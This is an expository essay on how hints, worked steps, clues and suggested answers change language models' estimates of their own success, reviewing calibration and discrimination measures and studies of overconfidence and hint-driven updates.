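# How hints, worked steps and tools change an AI model's estimate of its own competence

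## What help should do to a model's estimate of its own success

A large language model's self-assessment is its estimate of its own chance of success at work such as answering a question, writing software, searching for a proof or carrying out a long task on a computer. The accuracy of this estimate matters because the software around a model often acts on it. The software may pass a question to a search engine, a stronger model or a person if the estimate is low, and may let an answer through without a check if it is high.

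A user may give a model half a solution or a colleague's guess, and the surrounding software may fetch documents or run the model's code and return the output. Such help usually raises the model's chance of success, so its estimate of that chance should rise too. How much it should rise depends on two quantities. The unaided success rate is how often the model succeeds at a task without that help, and the aided success rate is how often the same model succeeds at the same task with it.

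### Ways of reading a model's confidence

The simplest way to get a model's estimate of its own success is to ask for it. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, showed GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a problem, told them not to solve it, and asked how likely they were to get it right, from 0 to 100%. Stated confidence of this kind is easy to collect and works with any model, but it is coarse. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that on one test ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their reports, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

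A researcher with access to a model's raw output can look at token probabilities instead. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including the letters A to D on a multiple-choice question. This works poorly when the model reasons in writing first. Once the reasoning has named C as the answer, that sentence heavily biases the probability of the letter C, as Michael and colleagues point out. A model's stated and token-based confidence can also disagree. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that the two agree more on easier tasks, but the trend across all eight tasks was too uncertain to rely on.

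Developers can also train a model to produce the estimate. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced two quantities that later work still uses. For P(True), the model proposes an answer and then gives the probability that it is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the estimated probability that the model knows the answer, given before anyone proposes one. To estimate P(IK), the researchers added a separate output to the model and trained it to predict the share of the model's sampled answers that were right. Although they trained it on questions without hints or source documents, P(IK) rose when they added either.

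It is less clear what such training teaches. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their accuracy on factual questions. The predictions followed true accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains they followed consistency, meaning how strongly a model's answers concentrate on one option. A model would therefore still predict high accuracy on a question where it makes the same error every time.

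The consistency of a model's answers can also serve as a measure of its confidence. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a model each problem in seven equivalent wordings and counted how many of the 21 possible pairs of answers agreed. The small model Qwen3-8B, for example, had correctly answered E to a problem about complex numbers. Across the seven rewordings, it answered E twice and A three times, and gave no readable answer twice. Only four pairs matched, for a consistency of 0.19, which suggests that the original correct answer was fragile.

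A model's internal activations can contain information about its correctness that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the activations of five open models. The probes predicted correctness better than the percentages the models stated.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or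 too low, so researchers also report overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus success rate. A negative value means underconfidence.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. If a model states the same confidence q on every task and succeeds at a rate a, its Brier score is (q − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term is zero only when q equals a, so a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

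Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, succeeds at 30, and assigns each one a 30% chance of success. All the answers fall in one bin, where confidence and success rate are both 30%, so the ECE is zero. But every success ties with every failure, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the estimates don't help a user decide which answers to keep. Suppose another model also succeeds at 30 tasks, but assigns 90% to each success and 80% to each of the 70 failures. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.59. A user could catch every error by learning to discard answers below 85%, but one who took the 80% at face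 value would accept 70 wrong answers.

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra behaved somewhat like that second model in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). It listed open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, put a probability on each, and then tried to settle them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its mean forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% for every problem. The AUROC was still 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Part of the gap between forecasts and results comes from how the list was made, because a model that picks problems by its own noisy estimate tends to pick the ones it overrates.

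### Before and after the answer

A model's confidence also depends on when it is asked. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) distinguishes advance confidence, which a model states before it attempts a task, from after-the-fact confidence in an answer it has already produced. A system that must decide whether to start a job needs the advance estimate, because the after-the-fact estimate can only help it decide whether to accept the result.

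An estimate made after an attempt should be better than one made before it, because the attempt provides evidence, and often the later estimate is better. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.500 before answering to 0.791 after, and GPT-5.4's calibration error on logic puzzles fell from 0.483 to 0.286. On the same puzzles, though, Claude's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472. An attempt can also mislead a model, because models tend to rate their own sampled answers as plausible. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an extreme case from a study by Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise 10.03 of 20 hand-drawn sketches, recognised 0.93 on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14.40. People in the same study lowered their estimates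 after the task.

The two kinds of confidence are harder to separate in reasoning models. A model that reasons before it replies can solve a short task while supposedly estimating whether it could, which is why Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero in their single-step tests. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) traced an apparent case of self-knowledge in mathematics to models solving the problems in this way. A reasoning model may likewise use a hint to work out the answer before it states its "advance" confidence.

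### How overconfident models are without help

Studies usually find that models are overconfident, with exceptions. Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success, though most distinguished tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail better than chance. Eleven models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy across Michael and colleagues' question sets. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90–100. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had a mean confidence of 98.5 and an accuracy of 82.9%. Claude Fable 5's confidence ratings were spread over more of the scale.

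Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was underconfident in all four categories of the 200 private questions in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Its Brier score of 0.103 tied for the best of fifteen models. Five of the fifteen did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

Discrimination varies just as much, and on some tasks it disappears. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on attributing an answer to an author of that age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a confidence score was mainly useful for identifying which model had produced it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey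 of the field, finds studies both for and against the view that models can judge their own work, which seems about right given these uneven results.

### How far confidence should move

When a model gets help, its stated confidence should change by as much as its success rate does. The excess update is the rise in stated confidence minus the rise in success rate, in percentage points. Suppose a model succeeds at a class of tasks 30% of the time and its stated confidence is 50%. With a hint, its success rate rises to 50% and its stated confidence to 85%, so the excess update is 15 points. When the hint is removed, its success rate returns to 30%, but its stated confidence falls only to 60%, which is 10 points higher than before the hint.

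| | Success rate | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hint | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| With the hint | 50% | 85% | 35 points |
| Without the hint again | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

Confidence rose by 35 points and success by 20, so the excess update is 15 points. This equals the growth in overconfidence, from 20 points to 35. The two are always equal because they are the same subtraction in a different order. A model can therefore update correctly and remain miscalibrated. If this model had stated 70% with the hint, its update would have been correct, but its confidence would still have been 20 points too high.

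The table shows two errors that need different remedies. With the hint, the model estimates 85% success but is right only half the time, so a user who trusts the estimate will accept too many wrong answers. After the hint is removed, the model overrates its unaided ability. Its estimate has risen 10 points to 60%, but its ability has not changed, so a system that relies on the estimate will assign it tasks it cannot do. The 20 points of success that the hint added, and that were lost when it was removed, are borrowed competence, meaning success that depends on help.

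Either error can occur alone. A model might state 85% with the hint and then drop back to 50%, or it might adjust correctly for the hint but keep some of the increase after the hint is gone. The estimate can stay raised only if something carries over. Using a model does not by itself change its parameters, so in a fresh session the same question should produce roughly the same 50%. The 60% can arise when the old hint, or the answer the model wrote with its help, is still in the model's context, or when developers have since trained the model on such episodes. The model may also learn a method from the hint that works on the next task. In that case unaided success would not fall all the way back to 30%, and some of the extra confidence would be justified. Only measuring success after the help is removed can show whether it is.

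Percentage points can mislead near the top of the scale. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence is 98.5%, so it can rise by only 1.5 points. If a hint lifted the model's success from 83% to 95%, the excess update would be −10 points or lower, and the model would look cautious even though its confidence had little room to rise. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), have no ceiling, and independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A hint that raises success from 30% to 50% adds 0.85 to the log-odds. The same increase raises a confidence of 50% to 70%, as the percentage-point rule does. It raises a confidence of 90% to about 95%, whereas the percentage-point rule gives an impossible 110%.

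Averages can mislead here too. Suppose a hint turns 20 of 100 tasks from failures into successes and is useless for the rest, and the model raises its confidence by 20 points on all of them. The average excess update is zero, but the uniform increase doesn't distinguish the tasks the hint solved from the others. A fair test also has to measure discrimination among the aided answers, meaning whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

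### The hard-easy effect

A more serious complication is that both people and language models tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

The clearest measurement comes from LifeEval, a test that Michael and colleagues built. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, then estimates the age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability, so the researchers can vary the difficulty while keeping everything else the same. Between the 1-year and 20-year windows, the true chance of success rose by 82 percentage points, from 9.6% to 92.0%, but average confidence rose by only 46, from 34.2% to 80.5%.

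If the wider window were counted as help, the excess update would be −36 points and models would seem modest about assistance, though a model whose estimates don't change with help would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model states 60% on every task, and succeeds 30% of the time without a hint and 50% with one. The hint reduces its overconfidence from 30 points to 10, even though the model hasn't taken the hint into account in its estimate.

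The usual explanation, which Michael and colleagues favour, is statistical. Difficulty affects success directly but affects confidence only through a noisy signal, so confidence changes less than success as tasks get harder or easier. How much less depends on the model. They regressed overconfidence on difficulty in LifeEval, where a coefficient of 0 means that overconfidence is the same at every level of difficulty and a coefficient near 1 means that confidence hardly responds to difficulty. The five reasoning models averaged 0.168 and the six chat models averaged 0.732, with Claude Haiku 3 at 0.996. All of these models' confidence may track difficulty less well on most other tasks, because LifeEval questions state the width of the window, which indicates how hard they are, and most tasks give no such indication.

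*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier generation of models, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on science questions from high-school to expert level. Their confidence responded weakly to difficulty, and less than people's did. When Llama gave an answer and a confidence together, its calibration error was 2.1 points on high-school biology, where it scored 90%, and 50.7 points on expert chemistry, where it scored about 31%. The researchers then asked the models to estimate in advance how many questions in a set of ten they could answer. Llama's error on expert chemistry fell to 22.2 points, but its error on college biology, an easy subject for it, rose from 1.4 to 17.1. Asking in advance seems mostly to have lowered Llama's confidence everywhere, while GPT-4o's estimates became more responsive to difficulty.

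Newer evidence is also mixed. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the hardest problems, but below that level their difficulty ratings barely tracked their own success. Results also depend on how confidence is measured. Bao and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that fail it, and correlated this with several confidence signals on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Disagreement among answers to reworded versions of a problem correlated with difficulty at 0.53 to 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking, while average token uncertainty correlated at only 0.24 to 0.26. A study that measures confidence by token uncertainty may therefore miss an effect of help that repeated answers would reveal.

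A model can also track how hard a question is without knowing its own ability. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could solve each item in six benchmarks. On factual questions, most of the variation in their answers came from a single scale of difficulty that all the models shared, and the models differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model said yes and another said no, the disagreement was almost no help in predicting which would do better, after adjusting for overall performance. If advance confidence mostly reflects how hard a question looks, a hint that makes the question look easier could raise that confidence whether or not the model can use the hint.

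Some of this can be controlled for. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, studied the same problem in comparisons between models. For a model that always states confidence q and succeeds at rate a, the ECE is |a − q|, so an overconfident model looks better calibrated when it gets more answers right. Across 40 comparisons, differences in accuracy and differences in calibration error correlated at −0.67. To correct for this, they reweight the more accurate model's answers until both models have the same success rate. The same arithmetic also applies to one model with and without a hint. In the worked example, each correct aided answer would count 0.6 times and each wrong one 1.4 times, lowering aided success from 50% to 30%. The model that always states 60% then correctly shows 30 points of overconfidence in both conditions. Another control is to compare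 the hinted tasks with unhinted ones that the model also solves half the time.

Without such controls, a negative excess update is hard to interpret because the hard-easy effect alone can produce one. A positive excess update is stronger evidence. In the worked example, overconfidence grew from 20 points to 35 even though the task became easier. If confidence had merely lagged behind the change in difficulty, overconfidence would have shrunk.

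## Hints that reveal part of the solution

A worked solution makes a convenient hint because researchers can control how much help the model gets by choosing where to cut the solution off. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022, in an early test of whether help changes a model's self-assessment.

Their 52-billion-parameter model had learned to estimate P(IK) from questions alone. One version was trained only on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and another was also trained on arithmetic, Python programming and completing story passages. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems that the researchers then used to test the effect of hints.

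### P(IK) with good, bad and irrelevant hints

The researchers gave a fixed fraction of a worked solution as a hint with each problem. P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of the solution. It rose more consistently in the version with the broader training, especially when the hint was incomplete.

That version also received hints that should not have helped. Bad hints were the model's own solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and distracting hints were solutions to other problems. P(IK) was lower with bad hints than with good ones, but the bad hints still partly misled the model. Distracting hints lowered P(IK).

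Bad hints, which are wrong solutions to the right problem, were probably harder to handle than irrelevant ones because the model has to check the steps to find the error, and in this test the errors were ones it had already made itself. A solution to another problem mentions the wrong people and quantities, so a model can recognise it as irrelevant without doing any maths. A model that follows a wrong solution will also succeed less often than with no hint, so even an unchanged P(IK) would be too high.

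Background text had a similar effect on trivia. The model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short one. TriviaQA supplies these articles with its questions, but a search system may return documents that don't contain the answer.

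Kadavath and colleagues call these responses appropriate, and the direction is right. But for both the hints and the articles they report only P(IK), not the model's success rate under the same conditions, so we can't compute the excess update. Suppose the model's unaided success rate on questions like the rodeo one was 18%. If the article raised it to 98%, which is plausible because the first sentence names the state, the 60-point rise in P(IK) was 20 points too small. If the article raised it only to 60%, the rise in P(IK) was 18 points too large.

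On GSM8K problems without hints, the version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident. The version with broader training, which responded better to hints, was overconfident, although it was better at telling which problems it could solve (an AUROC of 0.752 against 0.624). The only complete hint printed in the paper ends with the final answer. If the other complete hints do too, a model could succeed with them by copying the answer.

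### How much a partial solution helps

A later paper, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), supplies some of the missing accuracy figures, though for other models. The researchers wanted to forecast a large model's benchmark score from the scores of small ones. Small models score near zero on hard problems, which leaves no trend to extrapolate, so the researchers gave them parts of worked solutions to raise their scores. They did not ask the models how confident they were.

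A hint level, H, sets the amount of help, from 0 for no hint to 1 for the whole solution without its final answer. The researchers used it in two main ways:

- **Truncation:** the model sees the first part of the solution. At H = 0.5 it sees the first half.
- **Masking:** the model sees the solution at full length, but with a random share of the words, 1 − H, blanked out. At H = 0.5 it sees about half the words, scattered across every step.

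The researchers tested four families of released models on competition mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. They tested Delphi, a series of models that differ mainly in the amount of computation used in training, on GSM8K. For the two harder benchmarks, strong models wrote the solutions and then rewrote them to stop just before the answer. The researchers checked the 2,360 rewritten solutions and found six that still stated the answer.

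Success climbed steadily with H under masking, but under truncation it changed little until the model saw most of the solution. This is probably because the later steps of a solution depend on the earlier ones and often include the hardest part. A solution with half its words masked still gives some help with every step, while one cut off halfway gives no help with the last step. The weakest models gained little even from a complete solution. Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² arithmetic operations scored at most 12% on GSM8K under truncation, even at H = 1.

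The researchers fitted the results for each family with a single formula:

accuracy(C, H) = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C is the model's scale, measured as the base-10 logarithm of its parameter count or training computation. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. L and A are the lower and upper levels of the accuracy curve, and F sets a floor on the predicted accuracy of very weak models. β₁ and β₂ set how strongly scale and hints raise success, and β₃ shifts the whole curve. With six fitted numbers per family, the formula missed the measured accuracies by an average of 3.1 percentage points under masking and 3.3 under truncation.

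In the simplest case, where F and L are 0 and A is 1, the log-odds of success equal β₁C + β₂H + β₃. Every additional tenth of the solution then adds the same amount to the log-odds, and a model that updated correctly would add that amount to the log-odds of its confidence. In percentage points, though, the right update depends heavily on how often the model succeeds without the hint. If β₂ were 6, half a solution would add 3 to the log-odds, which would raise a 50% success rate to 95% but a 1% success rate only to 17%. If a model's success rate is at the floor F, a small hint does not raise it.

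Moran and Whiting found that confidence on factual questions mainly reflects how hard each question looks. If the same is true when models get a hint, a strong model and a weak one might raise their confidence by similar amounts, even though the hint helps one of them far more.

### Confidence halfway through a solution

The difference between truncation and masking suggests where a model's confidence is most likely to be inaccurate. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with the whole solution, and its confidence rises linearly from 5% to 85% as more of the solution is revealed. The success rates below are made up, but they follow the shape that van Adrichem and colleagues describe for truncation.

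| Share of solution shown | Success rate | Stated confidence | Excess update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| First 25% | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| First 50% | 8% | 45% | 37 points |
| First 75% | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| All | 85% | 85% | 0 points |

The model's confidence is right when it sees no hint or the full solution, but much too high when it sees only part of the solution. A study that compared only the first two conditions would find no error. With masked solutions, the same confidence would be about right at every level, because success would rise steadily along with confidence.

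This inference combines P(IK) results from a 2022 model with truncation results from other models, and neither study measured both confidence and success. P(IK) rose with the fraction of the solution shown, though not necessarily linearly. Still, short truncated hints would be a good way to test whether a model raises its confidence more than a hint warrants. The hard-easy effect distorts comparisons when help makes a task much easier, but the first quarter of a solution often doesn't. If success stays at 5% while confidence rises, the hint itself must have raised confidence without good reason.

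### Correct and irrelevant reasoning

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, also found that correct partial reasoning often helps very little. They tested ten open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on problems that each model solved at most once in eight attempts. They began the model's reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning on the same problem. On the maths problems that were this hard for all ten models, none solved more than 9.2% with this help.

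Models did better on the problems that the researchers selected for each model separately, solving 26.7% on average. But 18.6% of the openings already contained the correct answer, and models sometimes rejected it and went on to a wrong one. Partial solutions helped more with programming, where the best model solved 47.3% of the shared problems. A model that grew confident because the reasoning it was given looked expert would therefore overestimate itself more on the maths problems than on the programming ones.

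Li and Goyal also measured the effect of irrelevant reasoning, this time using problems that all fifteen models in the study solved on every attempt. Partway through a model's reasoning, they inserted a passage the model had written about a different question. Success on the maths problems fell from 100% to an average of 74.9%, so the drop in P(IK) that Kadavath and colleagues saw with distracting hints was at least in the right direction.

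The right drop in confidence varies greatly between models. Qwen3-1.7B still solved 98.4% of the problems after the interruption, while AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best ordinary maths scores of the fifteen models, solved only 33.4%. A 25-point cut would be right on average, but far too large for Qwen3-1.7B and far too small for AM-Thinking-32B.

Irrelevant text did the most damage at the start of the reasoning, before the model had restated the problem. When the researchers kept the model's own first paragraph, every model except AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B solved more than 83.5% of the problems on average. These tests inserted the text as part of the model's own reasoning, while Kadavath and colleagues labelled theirs as a hint. Models may be less affected by a labelled hint, so the actual drop in success in the 2022 experiment may have been smaller.

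### Length and quality

A longer hint contains more of the answer when the hint is a truncated solution, but length is a poor guide to the value of other hints. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed eight small models the questions they had got wrong, along with their faulty reasoning and the correct answers. Each model then wrote itself hints that did not reveal the answers, and tried the questions again with those hints.

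Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average. The hints may account for only part of that gain, because the models retried only questions they had got wrong and might have got some right on a second attempt without a hint. Across combinations of model and dataset, longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Many of the long hints contained repetition, unrelated statements or invented continuations of the problem.

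Successful and unsuccessful hints also used much the same keywords, so a model could not easily tell them apart by topic or vocabulary. If a model had learned from truncated solutions that longer hints make success more likely, it would be most overconfident with the worst of these hints.

### Hints written for people

The studies so far mostly used small or old models. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from late 2026 with hints that people had written for one another. The puzzles and hints come from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where members post riddles, ciphers and logic problems. Of the 255 puzzles in the main test set, 40 had at least one hint.

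Removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate on these puzzles from 55.3% to 44.7% (10.5 points before rounding) and Claude Opus 5.5's from 50% to 35%. Most of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints, where the two models' success rates fell by 23.5 and 26.3 points respectively. On puzzles with a single hint, success rates changed by at most 4.8 points.

These percentages represent net losses of only four puzzles for GPT-6.1 Sol and six for Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers also ran the unhinted puzzles twice with identical prompts. Accuracy moved by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles changed from right to wrong, and 9 to 13 changed from wrong to right. At that rate, about two of the 40 hinted puzzles would change each way by chance. Chance could therefore explain part of the GPT-6.1 Sol result, but is a less likely explanation for the larger Claude result.

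Hints of this kind are also a sign that a puzzle is hard. Even with the hints, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 55.3% of the hinted puzzles, compared with 78.5% of the others, presumably because authors tend to add hints when nobody is finding the answer. A well-calibrated model should therefore be less confident about a puzzle that comes with hints than about one that comes without, but more confident than it would be about the same puzzle with the hints deleted. An experiment that compared hinted puzzles with different, unhinted ones would mix these two effects and could make useful hints look harmful.

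### Confidence and accuracy measured together

Two studies measured confidence and accuracy at the same hint levels, though the hints were clues to an answer instead of steps in a solution. For *GRACE* (2025), Sung, Fleisig and colleagues had experts write 243 quiz questions, each a series of clues ordered from hard to easy. They recorded a model's guess and confidence as the clues appeared.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o were right less than half the time until they had seen at least 90% of the clues, yet they were overconfident early on. In live matches against human teams, a model interrupted the question once its confidence passed a set threshold. The two GPT models interrupted with wrong answers substantially more often than people did, and were less likely to interrupt when their current guess was right.

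This resembles the pattern in the truncation example, where confidence comes early and success comes late. But success comes late here partly because of how the questions were written. The writers could see the guesses of an older model, GPT-3.5, as they worked, and had instructions to keep it from answering correctly until at least the second-to-last sentence. On TrickMe, an earlier set of quiz questions, GPT-4 reached 80% accuracy after 60% of the clues. So how fast confidence should rise depends on how the writer has arranged the clues, which a model can't know in advance.

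In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison using four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. In one of their games, the model has to name a city. The model gets one clue at a time, for example that the city is in Asia, then that it is inland, then that it has a tropical climate, and guesses after each clue. All models got the same fixed clues, so none could improve its chances by asking better questions.

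The researchers measured confidence in five ways. They asked the model to state a percentage, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. They also sampled 20 answers and calculated the share that matched the guess. The last two measures were P(True) and a new one, P(Sufficient), which is the probability the model assigns to its guess being the only answer that fits the clues so far.

To measure calibration, they used a version of the ECE that groups guesses by the fraction of clues shown instead of by confidence. To measure whether confidence rose, they compared every pair of turns in a game and subtracted the share of pairs in which confidence fell from the share in which it rose. A score of 1 means that confidence always rose, and 0 means no trend. They also replaced some real clues with placebos, which were exchanges that lengthened the conversation but contained no information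 about the city. The results for Llama-3.1-70B on the city game were:

| Measure of confidence | Average gap from accuracy | Tendency to rise | Change after a real clue | Change after a placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 65.5 points | 0.17 | +12.5 points | +2.4 points |
| Stated after reasoning | 70.2 points | 0.18 | +10.0 points | +0.4 points |
| Agreement among samples | 56.9 points | 0.03 | +19.9 points | +0.8 points |
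| P(True) | 80.0 points | 0.03 | +7.0 points | 0.0 points |
| P(Sufficient) | 5.3 points | 0.82 | +13.3 points | −11.3 points |

On average, the model guessed the right city 18.6% of the time and stated about 81% confidence. It still distinguished real clues from placebos on every measure. P(Sufficient) came closest to the actual success rate, probably because many cities fit the early clues and this measure is based on a direct question about alternatives.

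Placebos misled other models more. For Llama-3.1-8B, P(True) rose by 11.8 points after a placebo and 9.7 after a real clue, so the growing length of the conversation could explain the whole increase. For Qwen2.5-72B, it rose by 14.6 points after a placebo and 29.3 after a real clue. P(Sufficient) also failed for Qwen2.5-72B on the city game, where it fell by 12 to 13 points after both real clues and placebos, even though it tended to rise strongly over whole games.

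The size of the gaps doesn't show whether these models update too much, because an overconfident model can update by the right amount and still be overconfident. The placebo comparison reports changes in confidence but not the matching changes in accuracy, so it shows whether confidence responds to information, but not whether it changes by the right amount. Any measure that rises as the conversation goes on also looks better in these games, because the researchers kept only games in which the clues eventually led another model to the correct answer.

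The layout of a hint can matter more than its content. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the conversation with a short summary of the clues. Accuracy changed little, but for Qwen2.5-7B in a game of twenty questions, P(Sufficient) fell from 63.1% to 13.2%. This is an excess update of roughly −50 points, even though the summary added no information. Experiments on hints therefore have to keep the layout fixed while varying how much the hint reveals.

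## Suggested answers and how far their source can be trusted

Unlike a partial worked solution, a hint like "my friend thinks the answer is C" gives a model no steps to check, so its value depends on how often the friend is right. If that rate is known, the correct update is easy to calculate.

### The correct update

Suppose a question has four options, and a source names the right one with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. If C is right, the source names C with probability r. If C is wrong, the source names it with probability (1 − r)/3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on C by the ratio of these two probabilities, so the log-odds of C should change by

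log(3r/(1 − r)).

- **r = 25%:** the ratio is 0.75/0.75 = 1, and its logarithm is 0. The source is only guessing, so the model should ignore it.
- **r = 80%:** the ratio is 2.4/0.2 = 12, a shift of 2.48. If the model gave C a 30% chance, the odds rise from 0.43 to 5.14, which is a probability of about 84%.
- **r = 5%:** the ratio is 0.16, and C falls from 30% to about 6%. A source that is nearly always wrong is evidence against its own answer.

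With only two options the 3 drops out, and the shift is zero at r = 50%.

Suppose the model had started with 60% on B in the 80% case. After the hint it should have 84% on C and 14% on B, so it should switch. Its confidence in its first answer falls by 46 points, but its confidence that it will get the question right rises by 24.

The formula assumes that the source is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a general version without this assumption. If C is a popular misconception, and a source that is right 80% of the time gives C in 90% of its errors, the ratio falls from 12 to 4.4 and the probability of C rises only to 66%. This matters when the source is another language model, which may make the same mistakes as the model it advises.

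### A professor, a friend and a dog

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured how much suggested answers influence real models. They tested three small reasoning models (Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B) on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. After each question, they added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", or the same sentence with "my friend" or "my dog" in place of the professor.

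For each model, the researchers picked 800 questions and one answer option per question to suggest, whether or not it was correct. They chose these pairs so that the model's rates of picking the suggested option without a hint were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They then ran every question 500 times per condition (200 for SmolLM3) and counted how often the model's final answer was the suggested option.

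All three sources had a large effect. Attributing an answer to a dog raised its log-odds by an average of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, and attributing it to a friend had about the same effect. For the professor, the shifts were 3.86 and 3.42. By the formula above, a shift of 2.40 is right for a source that is correct 79% of the time, and 3.86 for one that is correct 94% of the time. That much trust may be reasonable for a professor but not for a dog. SmolLM3's reasoning in one run included the sentence "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is."

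The average shift in log-odds was also about the same whether a model had chosen the suggested option 10% or 90% of the time without a hint. In percentage points the effect still varies a lot, since a shift of 2.40 takes 10% to 55%, 50% to 92% and 90% to 99%. The shares of the other three options fell by roughly the same proportion. Bayes' rule gives this pattern for any source of fixed reliability, so on average the models' updates took the correct form, though their size was wrong.

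Kawada and Kellis found a different pattern in nine models doing arithmetic, where outside evidence also weakened the model's existing preferences. It multiplied their log-odds by 0.20 to 0.65, when the correct factor is 1. A factor of 0.4 turns a 90-to-10 preference between two answers into about 71 to 29, before the new evidence is added. The difference may come from the method, because Kawada and Kellis read the probability of each answer directly, while Guo and colleagues counted final answers after open-ended reasoning.

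The shifts also varied widely between questions, even though the average was constant. For the dog hint, the standard deviation across questions was 1.2 in Qwen and 1.4 in Gemma. Much of this variation was common to all the sources. Questions with a large shift from the dog hint also tended to have a large shift from the friend hint (correlation 0.78 to 0.89) and, a little less reliably, from the professor hint.

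Guo and colleagues therefore write the shift as a sum, α + η, where α is the source's strength, the same for every question, and η is the susceptibility, which depends only on the question and the suggested option. They predicted the model's shift on a question with one source from its shifts on that question with the other two. The error was about a quarter to a third of the error from using the source's average alone. A model can thus be equally unsure about two questions but follow a suggestion much more readily on one of them.

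### Sources declared unreliable

The models may have assumed that a user who mentions a dog's opinion has a reason to. To rule this out, the researchers told Qwen and Gemma exactly how accurate the source was, using 200 questions per model. The prompt described an independent predictor that is right with a given probability and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, which is the case the formula covers.

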